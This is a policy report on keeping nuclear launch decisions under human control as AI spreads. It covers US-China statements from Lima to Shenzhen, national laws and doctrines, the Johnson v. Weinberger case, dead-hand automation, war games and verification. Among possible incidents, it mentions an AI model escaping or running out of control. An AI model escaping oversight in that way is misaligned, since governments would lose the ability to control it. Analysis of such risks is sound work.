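Sullivan told reporters that this was the first time the United States and China had made the statement. Asked how imminent the threat was, he said he did not believe anybody was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried that, over the longer term, two major nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" about nuclear weapons or AI.

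His approach was to start with a principle nobody could object to and build on it. He distinguished nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that help states avoid mistakes and miscalculation, from arms control, which covers how many weapons a state has and where it puts them. The Lima sentence belonged to risk reduction. He did not predict further steps, which he said would depend on whether China chose to take them.

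The statement is useful even though neither side was planning the kind of system it opposes. Such a statement is easiest to get before anyone has built the system and before a military service has a programme and a budget to defend. It may also help the opponents of automation inside each government, because an official who proposed an American or Chinese dead hand would have to explain why the president should contradict his predecessor's word or his own.

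The statement does less to ease the fear that would drive a state to automate. A leader who expects a decapitation strike will not be reassured by what the enemy says about how it makes launch decisions, particularly when he cannot verify it. The statement also does not include Russia, the one country known to have built a system like Perimeter.

Sullivan had a motive to exaggerate the agreement's importance, since the Biden administration had two months left. He claimed little for it, which makes his account more believable. He answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out.

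### From Lima to the "Super Intelligence" dialogue

Officials from the two countries had held a dialogue on AI before the Lima meeting, and the meeting's summary called it "candid and constructive". They did not hold another until almost two years after Lima. Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026, and *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) described the planned session as the first of its kind under Trump.

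That session took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry announced it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent did much of the preparation for what followed. Finance and commerce ministries know about chips, companies and export rules, but they do not run nuclear forces, and a promise about launch decisions would need people who do.

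Xi then made a state visit to Washington. At the White House on 24 September, he told Trump that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese foreign ministry. Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*, compares this with what Trump had posted online a few hours earlier. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China felt the same, and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. In the Chinese account of the meeting, however, Trump favoured more dialogue and cooperation.

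The two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their published versions, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, though the American one puts the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese one "in November 2026". Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons. The White House did mention them after the summit, when it reported that both leaders thought Iran must never have one, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

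The White House announced that both sides would now call AI "super intelligence", or SI, the name Trump prefers, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese version still called it AI, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The name itself is unimportant, but the discrepancy shows that an American announcement of a shared position may not match China's own documents, which is relevant when reading later claims about what the leaders agreed.

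### What the incident channel is for

Little so far supports some commentators' comparison of the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which suggests a tool for preventing nuclear war. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, these questions were still largely open. Bessent thought either country should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, but nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

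*What Will China and the US Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue?*, an October article by the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (2026), is the best public guide to Chinese thinking. It reports that people involved in the Chinese negotiations had found the September timetable very tight and were leaving the specifics for November. It suggests three subjects for that meeting. The first is a common scale of risk, including a definition of a serious loss of control. The second is a set of rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and with what consequences for a country that fails to report. The third is bringing more countries into the discussion. The article's example of an incident is a model that escapes or runs out of control, and it does not mention nuclear command.

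A channel built for that purpose would have been of little help when a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board the Chinese ship. No model had escaped, and the Americans had nothing to report until someone noticed the error. It could have helped if officers on the two sides had been able to talk while the aircraft were in the air. The September summit also produced a less noticed agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. That work is probably more useful than the AI channel in a false alarm of attack, whether or not AI caused it.

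### The broader claim from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Before the meeting, Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

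After returning from the trip, Bessent claimed more in a CNBC interview on 20 November. He said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements (Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

If Bessent reported it correctly, this goes well beyond Lima because it would also cover conventional war. It would include nuclear weapons by implication, since a nuclear strike is a major military action by any definition. But Bessent gave three different versions of the agreement in one interview. The first was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which covers every decision but also implies that machines will make some of them. The second was that AI should not be autonomous "for major military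 actions", and the third was that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The second and third would let a machine act alone in anything short of a major operation, and he did not define "major".

"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". An officer who presses a button when a light turns red is involved, and so was everyone who handled the false report about the ship.

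China's account of the same meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not confirm the military part, because it does not mention military AI or nuclear weapons. It reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua attributes the point about human control to Xi, while Bessent said both men had agreed to his version of it.

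| Occasion | Whose account | Role for humans | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation conference, 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Control and involvement | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions |
| Lima, November 2024 | White House | Control | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Washington, September 2026 | Chinese foreign ministry | Control | AI in general |
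| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xinhua | Control | AI in general |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent | Involvement | Major military operations, or any military decision |

Bessent may still be right. Governments often leave things out of their summaries, and Xi's general statement would cover military AI if he meant it without exceptions. But a Treasury secretary's recollection on television is a much poorer record than the Lima summary, in which the White House published the exact wording its officials had negotiated in advance. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, also pointed out that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work in practice.

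It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November has taken place. The talks were still to come on 17 November. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, the Chinese outlet Caixin published Gilad Abiri's commentary *What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?* (2026) with a photo caption that still described the next round as set for November. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and the two governments may count that as the promised dialogue, but Xinhua's account does not describe it that way.

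### Has the 2024 statement held?

Neither Xi nor Trump has repudiated the Lima statement. Xi, who made it with Biden, still leads China and keeps saying that AI must remain under human control, which presumably includes AI used with nuclear weapons. Trump never made the statement himself, and the nearest he has come is the agreement that Bessent described. In his public remarks about AI in September, Trump mostly opposed new limits, and he told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology.

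The AI announcements of 2026 left out the nuclear sentence, but Trump has not necessarily abandoned it. New administrations rarely go out of their way to repeat their predecessors' agreements, and trade officials negotiating about AI models had no particular reason to bring it up. Still, an informal statement depends on repetition more than a treaty does, because a treaty remains in force even when leaders stop mentioning it. The Lima sentence has no legal force, so its weight depends on whether the people now in office regard it as their own commitment, and it is unclear whether the Trump administration does.

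The Lima sentence has been less successful as the foundation Sullivan hoped it would be for further work on nuclear risk and AI safety. The two countries have started on AI safety, with a dialogue and a channel that still lacks rules. The most relevant step on nuclear risk is the faster work on crisis communications, although neither government has linked it to the Lima sentence. They have announced nothing about the questions the sentence left open, such as how far software may go in assessing a warning.

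Rivalry explains part of this. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, said after the September summit that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete with each other, which makes bold joint action very difficult. Other analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, but saw room for modest steps. Human control of nuclear launch ought to be one of the easier subjects to agree on, because neither country would gain commercially by giving it up. The Lima sentence doesn't cover AI in warning and planning, where agreement is harder because both militaries want the speed it offers.

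Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The unfinished business Reuters listed for that meeting is about tariffs.

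## Which national laws and policies keep the launch decision human?

No nuclear-armed state has published a binding law that forbids machines from ordering a nuclear launch. The United States has a statement of policy in a defence act, and Britain and France have made political pledges. Russia and China reserve the decision for their leaders, but neither has published a rule of its own against automating it. North Korea passed a law in 2022 that requires a nuclear strike to be launched "automatically" if an attack endangers its command system.

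### The American pledge and the American statute

The broadest American promise is in the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. In it, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The wording closely follows a joint promise by the United States, Britain and France at that year's non-proliferation conference, so it covers warning and advice as well as the launch.

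A posture review binds nobody outside the executive branch, and a new administration can replace it or stop referring to it. The Biden administration did not consistently repeat the promise abroad. In *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?*, Deeks and Waxman (2023) quote almost the same sentence from a declaration on military AI that the United States proposed to other governments in February 2023. The version those governments endorsed that November omitted it.

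Congress put a narrower principle into law in December 2024, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text under *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The section first gives Congress's opinion that AI could make early-warning networks and strategic communications more secure, improve planning and help scientists model how the weapons work, provided that it does not make these systems easier to compromise. It then declares a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and lists three things to protect: the functioning of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

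A positive human action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, so a missile that launched because nobody stopped it would violate the principle. But the principle applies only to carrying out the president's decision. As with the Lima sentence, an administration could argue that the president had made that decision by approving a list of responses in advance. If a machine then judged the attack and chose a response from the list, missile crews would still carry it out by turning their keys, without knowing a machine had done this. Unlike the 2022 pledge, the section also doesn't require a person to be involved in assessing the warning.

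The provision in the FY2025 NDAA states a policy but has little legal force. Congress wrote "should not" rather than "shall not", and included no spending ban, reporting duty or penalty. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a press release from Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes it as ensuring that final authorisation stays under human control. Its supporters wanted that guarantee, but the provision does not legally require it.

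Congress has been much stricter on other nuclear matters. For years its defence acts have barred the Pentagon from spending money to lower the alert level of land-based missiles or to cut their number below 400. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, shows that Congress wants to speed up nuclear modernisation but does not trust the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to carry it out. A ban on spending for automated launch would fit that pattern, and the Pentagon would find it much harder to ignore than a statement of policy.

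### What Trump's 2026 memorandum removed

For about 19 months the executive branch had a stricter rule than the statute. In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, on AI in national security. An accompanying framework turned the 2022 pledge into an instruction to officials. It barred agencies from certain uses of AI, including removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use.

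President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11, 2026). He did not name the framework, but "associated guidance" very likely includes it, since Biden's memorandum had called for the framework.

The nuclear ban seems to have been dropped because it was in the same document as rules the administration disliked, not because Trump was targeting it. In the new memorandum, he complained of bureaucracy, slow adoption and dependence on single suppliers, and did not mention nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes a broader change, in which the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, is responsible for how the armed forces use AI.

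Officials could restore the ban. Trump gave them 90 days, until 3 September, to write a new policy for AI in national security systems and produce a classified annex. A ban in a secret annex would bind American officers as firmly as a public one, but it would not reassure Russia or China.

Parts of the memorandum also favour human control. It requires that people be able to monitor and correct an AI system, and it defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals". A government lawyer could reasonably argue that a machine cannot be part of that chain, though this argument is weaker than an explicit provision on nuclear launch would be. The memorandum also cannot repeal section 1638, since a president cannot cancel a statute, and it directs agencies to use AI in accordance with the law.

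Trump also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. According to the Department of Defense, the 2023 version requires that such weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not specify how much judgment is appropriate. It also fits nuclear command poorly, because it regulates weapons, whereas an automated launch system might be a computer that sends orders to weapons built decades earlier. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, argues that people already confuse the existing categories and recommends tighter definitions.

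In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to write the phrase about human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027 would also require systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. A statute would be harder to change than a directive, which the defence secretary can rewrite. But requiring human responsibility would not guarantee human control, because a commander can be responsible for a launch he did not order.

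### Sole authority and the power to give it away

All these rules leave the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons in place. No statute names the president as the only person who may order their use. The authority rests on the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, a policy that President Truman approved in 1948, and procedures built up since. Congress had more control at first. Deeks and Waxman recount that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of the weapons to a civilian commission, which would hand them to the military only at the president's direction.

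Sole authority puts a human at the top of the system, but it also lets the president delegate, as Eisenhower did when he authorised commanders to respond without him. If an automated launch system existed, the president could switch it on without an adviser's consent. Building one alone would be harder, because Congress would have to fund it.

Most proposals to limit the president's authority would not address automated retaliation, because they would require a second official's agreement only when the United States uses nuclear weapons first. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, an article in the *National Security Law Journal*, notes that reformers largely leave retaliation to the president alone, and argues that this is right because there is so little time once an attack has begun. Advocates of a dead hand want to automate retaliation because of the same lack of time.

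In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues proposed the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would forbid using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for such a launch, with an autonomous system that is not under "meaningful human control." The ban would apply even if an enemy had already struck the United States. The bill goes further than section 1638 because it covers target selection.

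Law professors Deeks and Waxman considered whether such a law would be constitutional. A president's lawyers would probably object that the commander in chief decides how to fight. The Supreme Court once wrote that he may use the forces under his command in whatever way he thinks most effective. The bill's defenders could reply that if Congress may refuse to build a weapon, it may also limit how the military uses it. Deeks and Waxman found only one precedent for restricting a president's use of an existing weapon, a law on anti-personnel mines that Congress repealed before it had changed anything.

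They think presidents often exaggerate their exclusive power over tactics, but they also suggest a safer version of the bill. Congress could ban spending on *developing* an autonomous launch system, relying on its own power to decide what weapons the country has. This would also be more practical, because once the system existed, a president might have a constitutional right to use it in an extreme emergency, and engineers would struggle to build one that worked only when that right applied.

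A less familiar objection concerns the president's power to delegate. In 1860 Attorney General Jeremiah Black told President Buchanan that he could choose which officer should perform any particular duty, and Justice Department lawyers took a similar view in 1996. Deeks and Waxman expect the executive branch to conclude that a president may pick any actor for a military task, perhaps including a machine. That would stretch the older opinions a long way, because they concern officers and other people, who can question an order and face a court martial for what they do. A 1981 opinion that the president may arrange for the chain of command to work quickly in a crisis also refers to his civilian and military subordinates, and a computer is not obviously one of them.

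Deeks and Waxman doubt that the dispute would be clearly resolved. A president could sign the bill, declare that he would apply it only where it did not conflict with his powers as commander in chief, and add that he had no plans for autonomous launch.

### *Johnson v. Weinberger*

Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, had already tried to use the Constitution against automation. On 29 February 1984 he sued Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, without a lawyer, asking a court to declare a peacetime launch-on-warning capability unconstitutional. Johnson decided to act after cruise missiles arrived in his home town, according to his account in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an electronic newsletter (Neumann, 1985).

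Johnson defined this as any set of procedures that might launch missiles that could not be recalled in response to an electronic warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that fighting had begun. He argued that the response time was too short for competent human judgment, which made the capability "essentially autonomous" and created a substantial chance of accidental war through computer error. He said it therefore surrendered Congress's power to declare war and the president's power to command the forces. A separate claim relied on the United Nations Charter's duty to settle disputes peacefully.

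The district court dismissed the case in July 1984 under the political question doctrine, which holds that the Constitution leaves some disputes to the president and Congress. Johnson appealed, this time with a lawyer, Claudia Brisson. The three judges at the hearing on 10 July 1985 took the argument more seriously than the dismissal might suggest, according to the transcript, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985).

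One of them restated Johnson's theory in a stronger form. He said that if a computer would decide whether to strike, with no human taking part, then switching on the system was itself a decision to fight a nuclear war, and effectively a declaration of war that Congress had not made. John Penrose, for the government, answered that Congress had approved the capability by funding it. A judge replied that funding something does not amount to approving it. A judge also remarked that a nuclear launch would be "very limited in time for everyone" after Penrose suggested that it might count as limited military action because it would be limited in time.

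Penrose said the issue was whether launch on warning belonged in a court, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He also used the decapitation argument, saying that a submarine near Washington might land a missile in three minutes, or soon in 90 seconds. Under Johnson's theory, he said, the Constitution would stop the president and Congress from preparing any response. One judge thought the ability to respond might deter such an attack.

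Johnson's case was weakest on the facts. The judges asked repeatedly whether the United States already had the capability or was only developing it. Brisson first said the complaint alleged that it already existed, then seemed to accept that it was still being developed, then said again that it existed and that the complaint might need amending. Johnson wanted to rely on public information and did not plan to call military witnesses about their orders. Anyone who sued over a secret automated system would have the same difficulty establishing the facts.

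The courts never ruled on whether launch on warning is constitutional. The Ninth Circuit later considered a California resident's challenge to it, but that case did not stop the policy either. Johnson was also challenging a broader policy than automated launch, since under launch on warning a president still has to choose. His claim would have been stronger against a system that involved no human after the alarm. Even then, a court would probably hesitate to decide how much human judgment nuclear retaliation requires, and a clear statutory prohibition would give it a much stronger basis for a ruling than the Constitution alone.

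### Britain and France

The British government promised in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. The word "political" usefully excludes a system in which the only human is a junior officer following a checklist. The British promise covers the warnings and advice that politicians rely on less fully than the joint promise with the United States and France does.

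No act of Parliament sets out who may order a British launch. The prime minister's authority rests on convention and the Crown's prerogative powers over the armed forces, so a future government could withdraw the 2022 promise to keep the launch decision human without a vote in Parliament. The letters of last resort fit that promise reasonably well, because the prime minister writes the instructions and a submarine captain carries them out.

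France has a firmer rule about who decides. Under regulations dating back to a 1964 decree, the president gives the order to use nuclear weapons, and the chief of the defence staff is now responsible for ensuring that the forces carry it out. The regulations do not mention AI. On that subject, France relies on the 2022 joint promise, which is a political commitment. The government could change the regulations by another decree, without asking parliament.

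### Russia and China

Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. Vladimir Putin approved the current version by decree in November 2024 and can change it by another decree. The doctrine does not promise to keep machines out of the decision, and Russia has not joined the American, British and French pledge.

The doctrine also shows how much importance Moscow attaches to its command system. It allows nuclear use in response to an attack, nuclear or not, on critical government or military sites that would disrupt the nuclear forces' response. On paper, this leaves the choice with the president. Perimeter exists for the case in which he can no longer make that choice, and his earlier agreement to switch it on is then the only link between his authority and the launch. Russian lawyers could argue that this agreement is enough. The doctrine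 does not specify whether a crew must still act after Perimeter is switched on.

China has the most restrictive declared policy on when nuclear weapons may be used. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has promised never to use them first. According to its defence white papers, the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that Xi Jinping heads, directly commands the nuclear forces. A state that keeps this promise and can still retaliate after an attack has little need for an automated system that launches quickly. For decades China acted accordingly, keeping its force small and, as far as outsiders could tell, storing warheads apart from most of its missiles.

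That is changing. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards "early warning counterstrike", the Chinese term for launch on warning. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon estimated that Chinese satellites could detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and that a warning could reach a command centre within three to four minutes. If the missile's flight took 30 minutes, that would leave about 26 minutes to check the warning, decide and launch. The Pentagon has an interest in presenting China as a growing threat, but commercial satellite photographs also show hundreds of new silos, and a state is most tempted to launch missiles early when they are in known, fixed positions.

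Beijing can argue that launching on warning is compatible with its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, provided the enemy has actually fired. If China launched on a false alarm, it would be the first to use them, whatever its leaders believed. China therefore has more reason than most nuclear-armed states to keep people involved in assessing warnings. Yet its only specific commitment on human control of nuclear weapons is its 2024 statement with the United States, which covers only the decision to use them.

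### North Korea's "automatic" strike

On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear policy. It gives Kim Jong Un all decisive powers over nuclear weapons, with a command organisation to assist him. If an attack places the command system in danger, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" against the attackers, following an operation plan decided in advance, according to the official English translation.

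"Automatically" more likely describes standing orders to people than a machine, because officers carry out an operation plan decided in advance. The American Furtherance orders used the same word in the 1960s for a response that involved no computer. North Korea has no known satellites that detect missile launches, and no outsider has identified a network of sensors like Perimeter's. The main evidence for a machine is that North Korean state media have reported exercises with a nuclear management system called "Nuclear Trigger". The name suggests a link between command posts and launch units, but the reports do not explain what the system does by itself.

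The North Korean law would be dangerous even if it were carried out through standing orders. Perimeter requires signs of nuclear explosions and lost communications with the high command. The North Korean condition is much looser, because a conventional attack is enough if it endangers the command system. Someone has to judge whether that has happened, perhaps during an air raid with the telephones out. An officer who launches without confirmation may start a nuclear war over a raid aimed at something else, but waiting risks execution for disobedience if the attack is real.

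The law makes more sense as a public threat. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leaders if they use nuclear weapons, so Kim has an obvious reason to convince Seoul and Washington that killing him would not prevent retaliation. North Korea published its rule, unlike the Soviet Union, which kept Perimeter secret, but publication does not prove that the orders exist. For subordinates to carry them out, Kim would have to give them usable weapons and permission to fire without him. That would take a great deal of trust from a ruler who has had senior officials executed, so he may prefer to make the threat without delegating that power.

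North Korea's law is formally binding, which makes it an uncomfortable comparison for the democracies. But it does not keep a human in control once the command system is in danger, and it does not bind Kim in practice, since he could change it at any time.

### India, Pakistan and Israel

India and Pakistan have rules about who decides on a nuclear launch, but none deals specifically with AI. In January 2003, India's cabinet published the main points of its nuclear doctrine, stating that only the civilian political leadership could authorise nuclear retaliation, through the Nuclear Command Authority. The cabinet also approved alternate chains of command for retaliatory strikes "in all eventualities", without describing them. These appear to pass authority to human successors, rather than to an automated system, if an attack kills the leadership.

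Pakistan gave its National Command Authority a statutory basis in 2010. The prime minister chairs the authority, and its members include senior ministers and commanders. The statute gives it control over nuclear weapons but does not specify how it must decide to use them or what software may do on its behalf. Missiles can travel between India and Pakistan in well under ten minutes, so both countries have as much reason as Russia or the United States to worry about having too little time to decide.

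Israel has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons, and it has no published rule on who may use them.

| State | Commitment | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human in the loop for informing and executing nuclear decisions | Executive policy; an administration can replace it | October 2022 |
| United States | AI should not compromise positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions | Statement of policy in a statute; no penalty | December 2024 |
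| Britain | Human political control at all times | Government policy | June 2022 |
| France | Human control and involvement, jointly with the United States and Britain; the president gives the order | Political pledge; decree for the president's role | 2022; 1964 |
| Russia | The president decides; no pledge on AI | Presidential decree | November 2024 |
| China | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint statement with the United States; not binding | November 2024 |
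| North Korea | Kim decides; "automatic" strike if an attack endangers command | Statute | September 2022 |
| India | Only civilian political leaders may authorise retaliation | Doctrine approved by the cabinet | January 2003 |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority controls the weapons | Statute; nothing specific on AI | 2010 |
| Israel | None published | None | None |

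## How could human control of nuclear launch fail?

A government could automate its launch system, most plausibly in a crisis, by switching existing equipment to an automatic mode. Its rivals probably could not tell, because the only difference might be in software or in a crew's orders. People could also keep full authority over launches but order one because an AI system had given them a false picture of events. This second failure is more likely, because AI already handles much of the information that military officers use. A ban on automated launch would not prevent it.

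### Why a state might automate

Few laws prohibit automated launch, so its adoption depends largely on whether leaders want it. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that they would not, because politicians trust their own judgement too much to surrender the most important decision of their lives, and voters would punish anyone who proposed it. It argues that autocrats are even less willing to share power. The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

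This is a good argument about leaders who are alive and in contact with their forces. But a dead hand is meant to work when the leader can no longer decide anything, so he gives up little power by having one while he lives. An autocrat might even prefer it to giving officers the authority to launch in advance. The procurement study is also limited evidence, because a military that wanted a secret launch system would be unlikely to publish a request for one.

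Fear of accidents is probably a stronger restraint. According to the more credible testimony, the Soviet General Staff rejected an automatic trigger for this reason, even though Soviet leaders dreaded a decapitation strike.

A government is most likely to overcome its fear of accidents if it expects an attack on its leaders and doubts that enough weapons would survive to retaliate. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* describes Russia as acutely worried about cyber interference with its nuclear systems, and China's limited arsenal as particularly easy to disable. However, China's hundreds of new silos should make that harder. AI may add to such worries. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, warns that an attacker could use AI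 to find previously hidden weapons. Their owner might then feel pressure to use them before losing them.

The states with the fewest survivable weapons tend to have the poorest sensors. North Korea could probably build a crude machine that launched whenever it lost contact with the leadership, but without sensors to confirm a nuclear attack, it would be extremely prone to launching by accident.

A government might also automate because it believes that a rival has done so. This reason is weaker than it seems, because the rival's automated system would not stop the government's own submarines from retaliating. The United States did not copy Perimeter after learning about it in 1993, but the Cold War was over by then, and a more frightened government might react differently. AI Frontiers cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union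 was ahead. An automation gap could be just as imaginary, and it would be harder to disprove because automation, unlike bombers, cannot be photographed.

None of the larger nuclear powers therefore looks likely to adopt automatic launch openly in peacetime. Switching to it during a crisis is more plausible, because fear of a decapitating strike would be greatest then. This is especially true of Russia if Khalin is right that its equipment already has an automatic mode, since it would not have to fund or build anything.

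### War games with a hacked command system

A series of war games about cyberattacks on nuclear command provides some evidence of how people might behave in such a crisis. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the results from 580 players in 115 teams. The players took part at universities, military colleges and a national laboratory, in several countries and online. About 71 per cent were American, more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16 per cent called themselves nuclear experts.

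Each team of four to six people played a national cabinet, with a head of state and ministers. Their country and its neighbour were equally strong, and both had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed border region and took over the region. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The teams wrote a response plan for each scenario, and the game took about three hours.

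Schneider and colleagues varied only which side could hack into the other's nuclear command system. Some teams had this ability, some learned that the enemy had it, some were in both positions and some in neither. Such an attack would probably succeed and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time.

| Team's position | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used its cyber weapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
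|---|---|---|---|
| Can hack the enemy; own system secure | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Can hack the enemy; own system vulnerable | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Cannot hack the enemy; own system vulnerable | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Cannot hack the enemy; own system secure | 28% | Had none | 0% |

The games did not support many scholars' expectation that a vulnerable command system would tempt a state to strike first, while it still could. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with their own cyber weapon used them in the second. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second thought it made their team more restrained about nuclear use, and some doubted that their weapons would work.

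Overconfidence was the greater danger. Players had more confidence in their own cyber weapon than in the enemy's, although the briefings described both in nearly the same words. In the second scenario, a little over 30 per cent of the teams without such a weapon included one in their plans anyway. Teams often planned to combine the hack with air strikes or special forces raids on the enemy's nuclear weapons. However, the figures for nuclear use depend on very few teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 per cent is at most six teams, and the difference between 21 and 11 per cent is about three teams.

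The vulnerability also led many teams to give launch authority to lower commanders or to machines, so that they could still retaliate. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to inform the enemy of this. A third proposed announcing that every nuclear site, including the submarines, could launch by itself if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

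These plans show that intelligent people under pressure will consider a dead hand unprompted, but not how often real cabinets would choose one. Schneider and colleagues do not say exactly how many teams did so, and they deliberately made the cyber threat more severe than they thought likely in a real command system. The teams also faced no live opponent and no consequences. They could create an automatic launch system by writing a sentence, while a real government would need years unless it already had the equipment.

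Each team played alone, so the games could not test how the two tendencies would interact. Many players used their cyber weapon because they considered it less escalatory than other options. If a government cut its enemy's command links just after the enemy had ordered its forces to launch if those links were lost, this seemingly cautious choice would start a nuclear war. Perimeter protects against this by also requiring nuclear explosions, but the plan to retaliate after any successful attack on the command system does not.

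### What could a rival detect?

A promise between two governments not to automate nuclear launch would be hard to verify. A War on the Rocks article about limits on the use of AI chips lists four questions that apply to any such promise, and all four are hard to answer for automated launch: what inspectors must observe, who must reveal it, what else the inspectors would learn, and whether they would detect a violation soon enough.

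Inspectors can count missiles and measure silos, but Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that they cannot weigh or count software. If a government showed inspectors its launch program, they would still need proof that the real system ran the same program and that nobody would replace it after they left. Finding a crew in the bunker would not prove that a launch required human action, because the equipment might be able to send the order without the crew. If the equipment had both manual and automatic modes, an operator could switch it to automatic minutes after an honest inspection.

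The inspectors would also learn which sensors, links and bunkers the system depended on, and so how to disable it, which gives even a state with nothing to hide enough reason to refuse. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* notes that cyber operations against nuclear command give governments rational incentives to misrepresent the balance of power in a crisis. Governments also have incentives to misrepresent automation. One that wants to coerce an opponent may pretend to have automated retaliation, and one that wants to look responsible may deny it, so neither statement is strong evidence.

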